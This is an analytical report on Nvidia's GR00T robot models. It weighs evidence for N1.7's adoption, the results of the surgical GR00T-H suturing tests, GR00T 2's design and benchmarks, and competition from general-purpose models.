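Nvidia's July post has a longer list of humanoid makers and AI companies, including 1X, Agility, ANYbotics, Schaeffler and Skild AI. Nvidia wrote that these companies were integrating "components of the GR00T platform such as Isaac Teleop, Sim, Lab, and ROS". All four are tools around the model, and a company can use all of them with its own model. NEURA and Noble Machines are also on this list, but their inclusion is not further evidence for the claim about N1.7.

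Nvidia's other March release has an even broader list. It includes ABB Robotics, Figure, KUKA and Medtronic, which were "building on NVIDIA technology". That phrase could apply to a company using only Nvidia's graphics cards.

In July, Nvidia expected Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, ETH Zurich and the research institute Ai2 to experiment with the platform. Nvidia (2026) had already named most of them in June, when it announced a reference humanoid, a standard laboratory robot design built around Jetson Thor and the GR00T platform. Those laboratories will probably try a GR00T model, if only because the robot comes with the software, but Nvidia did not report in either announcement that they had done so.

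Some partners also have a financial tie to Nvidia. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists the South Korean start-up RLWRLD among the developers using Nvidia's latest robotics technology, and mentions that Nvidia planned to invest in it. The partnership is no less real, but an endorsement from such a company carries less weight than one from a paying customer.

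### LeRobot and the community's models

The integration into Hugging Face's LeRobot probably helped ordinary developers more than any of these partnerships. Before July, they had to work in Nvidia's own code. Afterwards, they could train N1.7 with the same library they used for π0 or SmolVLA, a small VLA from Hugging Face, and test the results in the same simulated scenes. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the aim was to turn research into "something people can study, adapt and build on" (Nvidia and Hugging Face). The shared library makes it easier for developers to try N1.7 and to switch to another model if that one does better.

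To show the partnership's reach, the companies cited Hugging Face's 16 million AI developers, Nvidia's 3 million robotics developers, and more than 15 million downloads of an Nvidia dataset with 350,000 robot trajectories. These figures don't measure how many people use N1.7. Downloads of the model's backbone don't either, because developers also use the backbone by itself.

Developers have published versions of N1.7 adapted to the SO-101 hobby arm, a pair of YAM arms, two Piper arms that flatten a T-shirt, and a Unitree G1 that walks while carrying an apple. In July, Nvidia added its own apple-moving model for the G1 in ONNX format, so developers can run it without exporting it first (Nvidia).

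These models are weak evidence of success. Few have a published success rate. One that does, the model for the walking G1, succeeded in seven of ten simulated attempts. For some models, it isn't possible to retrace how they were made. The card for the YAM model, *GR00T N1.7*, lists the training time, cost and exact code version as unknown because the team reconstructed the card afterwards from leftover files. Other people can still download the model and test it, but they can't check Nvidia's partner lists this way.

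### Use in research

Researchers have documented their use of N1.7 much better than companies have. Li and colleagues ran it on dexterous hands, Chand and Villa Floran measured how many demonstrations it needs, and Lee and colleagues built a new training method on top of it. In most of this work, N1.7 is a baseline against which a team measures its own idea. Researchers often use open models this way, which is useful because it produces test results that the model's maker didn't choose.

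Citations are weaker evidence of adoption, because a citation alone doesn't show that anyone ran the model. *HumynexSurg-1* (2026), which presents a dataset of liposuction by expert surgeons, cites both N1.7 and its surgical version, so people outside Nvidia knew of the surgical version within about three months of its release.

### GR00T-H: the surgical version

Surgery is the furthest that Nvidia and outside institutions have taken GR00T from its original purpose. It is a hard test because tissue stretches and tears, the camera is an endoscope, and a wrong cut can't be undone. Today's surgical robots depend almost entirely on a surgeon who steers them in real time. On an earlier benchmark called SutureBot, three large general robot models (GR00T N1, π0 and another VLA) all did worse than ACT, a much smaller imitation-learning network trained from scratch on about six hours of suturing.

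Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, blamed the lack of surgical data. The largest earlier public dataset with both video and instrument movements held about 20 hours, all from one type of robot. They worked with more than 50 institutions to assemble 119 datasets, totalling 780 hours from 20 robot platforms. About 499 hours come from operations on patients. The British company CMR Surgical supplied 489 of those from its Versius robot, which is more than 60% of the whole collection. The rest includes practice on silicone models, animal tissue and simulators, plus 54 hours of ultrasound work.

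Each institution had recorded its robot differently. The software for GR00T-H converts the recordings to relative movements of the instrument tip, much as N1.7 does for human wrists. It also has to correct for two features of surgical consoles (Nvidia's *GR00T-H* (2026)). A surgeon can press a clutch to reposition the hand controls while the instruments stay still, and the console shrinks large hand movements into small ones at the instrument. Without these corrections, a network would learn from hand movements that the instruments did not make.

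The first GR00T-H, released in March 2026, started from N1.6. Nvidia post-trained it on 601.5 hours of the collection, from seven types of robot, according to the *GR00T-H* model card. Nelson and colleagues then compared it with plain N1.6, with ACT and with LingBot-VA, a world action model. All four received further training on the suturing task. Each made 20 attempts to put a stitch in a silicone pad, and an attempt ended at the first failure. The table shows how many attempts were still going after each stage that the researchers report for most of the models.

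| Model | After passing the needle across | After pushing it through the pad | After tying the knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| ACT | Not stated | 4 | 0 |
| LingBot-VA | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Only GR00T-H ever finished the full task, and its five successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 49 percent. Separate tests of individual steps give stronger evidence that surgical post-training helped. With all six hours of suturing demonstrations, GR00T-H averaged about 73 percent, ACT 50 percent and N1.6 37 percent. With two hours, GR00T-H and ACT both averaged 47 percent, and N1.6 averaged 20 percent. GR00T-H also beat N1.6 on two other surgical robots, one of which had supplied only 22 minutes of task data.

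Next, the researchers moved to skin-on pork belly and divided a complete stitch into 29 steps. GR00T-H tried each step ten times and averaged a 64 percent success rate. It picked up the needle and tied the knots every time, but cut the thread in only two of ten attempts in one step and three of ten in another.

An average of 64 percent sounds closer to a working system than it is, because a stitch needs every step. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the separate rates. The two cutting steps alone limit it to:

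0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Eight other weak steps, such as opening the wound and grasping the end of the thread, had success rates between 30 and 80 percent. Including them lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,500. A robot that could notice a failure and try again would do much better. But GR00T-H can't detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, and Nelson and colleagues give this as one reason it isn't ready for animals or people. They propose animal studies, under regulatory oversight, as the next step.

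All these results are for the version based on N1.6. In June 2026, Nvidia released GR00T-H-N1.7, which was trained on the same collection. Its README contains no test results, and the main stated change is the commercial licence. Nvidia counts 16 robot platforms for the new version and seven for the old one, but describes the data as the same, so the higher figure may only mean that the software has settings for more robots.

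Interest looks modest so far. The older GR00T-H had 374 downloads in a month, and an archived copy of Nvidia's page for the newer one shows four likes. Nvidia has named Moon Surgical and Rob Surgical as adopters of its healthcare robotics technology (GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases open physical AI models for healthcare robotics*), but did not specify GR00T-H. Both companies contributed to the dataset. A commercial licence doesn't authorise anyone to operate on patients, and Nvidia's model card for the first version rules out clinical use.

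### From GR00T N2 to GR00T 2

Jensen Huang previewed N1.7's successor, GR00T N2, in the March keynote that accompanied N1.7's announcement. N2 is a world action model based on an Nvidia research project called DreamZero. DreamZero belongs to a group of robot models that replace the language-trained backbone with one trained on video. Nelson and colleagues explain that this is attractive because a network trained to predict video has already learned a good deal about how objects move. Nvidia said in March that N2 succeeded at new tasks in new environments more than twice as often as leading VLAs, and promised to release it by the end of the year.

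Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. It is almost certainly the finished N2, since both are world action models, the release date fits, and Nvidia had already dropped the N from N1.7's name in July. But Docca's launch post for Nvidia describes GR00T 2 as built on Cosmos and doesn't mention N2 or DreamZero, so it's unclear how much of the March model remains.

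The change of design is larger than any between N1 and N1.7. Let *o* be what the robot observes now, *l* the instruction, *a* the next movements and *o′* what the camera will see afterwards. A VLA such as N1.7 learns which movements are likely:

p(a | o, l)

A world action model learns which movements and which future images are likely together:

p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) · p(a | o, l, o′)

When a robot pushes a part into a slot, the model has to predict both the path of the arm and what happens once the part touches the slot. This helps with human video because any clip contains a before and an after, so the model can learn the first factor on the right-hand side from it even if nobody knows the exact hand movements. GR00T 2 predicts both with a single diffusion transformer, as Yi Yuqin (2026) explains in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. N1.5 used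 a milder form of the idea, called FLARE, which predicted a compact summary of the future image.

The amount of video grew accordingly. Nvidia used about 403,000 hours of footage of people working, along with recordings from handheld grippers, which are tools shaped like a robot's hand that a person uses to do a task.

| | N1.7 | GR00T 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | VLA | World action model |
| Human video | 20,854 hours | About 403,000 hours |
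| Handheld-gripper recordings | None reported | About 10,000 hours |
| Robot demonstrations | About 11,000 hours | About 23,500 hours |
| Predictions per second on Jetson Thor | 6.9 to 25.1, depending on optimisation | About 8, for the smaller Turbo version |
| Weights | Public since April 2026 | Planned for December 2026 |

Human video makes up about 92 percent of these hours for GR00T 2, compared with about 65 percent for N1.7 when its simulated data is excluded. Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of GR00T 2's human video, roughly a quarter of the total. That isn't enough to repeat the pretraining, but it is far more than outsiders received of the human video used for N1.7.

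### What GR00T 2 can do

Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. Without any demonstration, it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts on average. With one demonstration per task and some fine-tuning, the rate rose to 71 percent, and with five demonstrations it reached 95 percent. Docca reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration. This measure is more flattering than the average success rate because one lucky attempt is enough to count a task as completed.

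The result with five demonstrations matters most to developers. According to Yi, five demonstrations are less than three minutes of robot data, and the fine-tuning takes about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Nvidia's apple example for N1.7 uses 400 demonstrations. The 80-to-1 ratio doesn't measure progress, because the tasks differ and Nvidia never tried to find the smallest number that would work for the apple. But N1.7 needed hundreds of demonstrations to do well in the LIBERO tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

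GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations on another body, an ability Nvidia calls X-Adapt. In a chemistry experiment, people demonstrated with their own hands how to lay filter paper in a funnel and wet it, and a robot then did this with a success rate of 65 percent. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60 percent of attempts after demonstrations with a handheld gripper. Docca describes this as transfer "without robot demonstrations", which is true of the particular task, but Yi points out that the receiving robot still needs some general movement data so that the model can adapt to its hardware. EgoScale's one-shot experiment had needed at least one robot demonstration of each new task.

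More human video helped here too, raising average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 percent. Progress includes partly finished attempts, so the rate of complete successes was presumably lower.

For long jobs, Nvidia uses a separate reasoning model to supervise GR00T 2. The supervisor plans the work, checks each result and calls other tools if a part falls. In a test with three kinds of toy, the robot assembled 97 or 98 of every 100 toys with the supervisor and 71 to 84 without it. Nvidia never published such a comparison for N1.7. The test suggests that a supervisor that can see and respond to mistakes is useful even with an action model much stronger than N1.7.

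None of this is a comparison with N1.7, since Docca and Yi give no score for N1.7 on the same tasks and the "leading VLA models" in the March announcement are unnamed. In November, GR00T 2 ranked among the top three VLAs and world action models on four public benchmarks. One of them was RoboLab, where N1.6 had completed 7.2 percent of its attempts, so GR00T 2 is very probably better than N1.7. How much better it would be on a developer's chosen robot and task is still unknown.

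The first users of GR00T 2 are also at an early stage. Nexuni is testing it for laundry handling, Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it. MicroAGI has trained it further by trial and error to swap Ethernet cables with a YAM arm. None of the four companies Nvidia named for N1.7 in March is on this list.

### Competition from general-purpose models

GR00T 2 arrived on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that can also control robots. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for two-armed robots, it scored 64.9 percent, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. In October, Nvidia's researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through an agent program, completed 74.8 percent of the tasks on RoboLab, more than any of the specialised robot models in the comparison.

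However, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on an action. GR00T 2 Turbo needs about 0.124 seconds on the computer inside a Unitree G1, about 150 times less, and the optimised N1.7 needs even less. A robot can wait 18 seconds when choosing which box to open, but that is too long when it must react to a box slipping from its hand. This favours the arrangement in Nvidia's toy test, where a slow general model plans and a fast specialised one controls the movements. N1.7 could also control the movements, although Nvidia has not published a test of it with such a planner.

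### Are the weights available?

Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2's weights, code and adaptation instructions in December. In mid-November, Maldonado found no licence for them. Nvidia listed GR00T 2 in a press release about its open models on 1 December, but it is unclear whether developers could download the files by 5 December. Being listed as open doesn't show that they could, since Nvidia had announced N1.7 as "now available" a month before its weights appeared. Nvidia has said that future GR00T models will use the simpler OpenMDW licence, and GR00T 2 would be the natural first model to do so.

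### Reasons to keep using N1.7

A company that already runs a robot on N1.7 has mostly practical reasons to stay with the model. It has collected its data, tested the robot around people and accepted a licence whose conditions it knows. Switching to a new model would mean repeating the tests, and a better average score in Nvidia's laboratory doesn't guarantee fewer failures on a particular packing line.

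N1.7 is also the better understood of the two. Outside researchers have published results for it with few and many demonstrations, on simulated arms and real hands, and several of those results are unfavorable. Developers have found faults in its software and documented fixes. Its speed on Jetson Thor is known, as is how to connect it to SONIC for a robot that walks. Nearly all the figures for GR00T 2, by contrast, come from Nvidia.

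A world action model may also be hard to adapt. LingBot-VA did worst of the four models in the suturing test. Nelson and colleagues warn against blaming its design, because it was trained on about 50 hours of surgical data, compared with 600 for GR00T-H. But they also note that such a model has many extra settings, from the frame rate of the predicted video to the number of denoising passes for images and for actions, which gives a small team more to get wrong.

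The case is weaker for a team that is only starting. If five demonstrations really are enough for most tasks, recording 400 for N1.7 in December 2026 would waste days of an operator's time. Such a team could reasonably build the robot, record a small set of demonstrations and try N1.7 while waiting for GR00T 2's files and licence. The recordings should remain useful, since a newer model will also need examples of how that robot moves.
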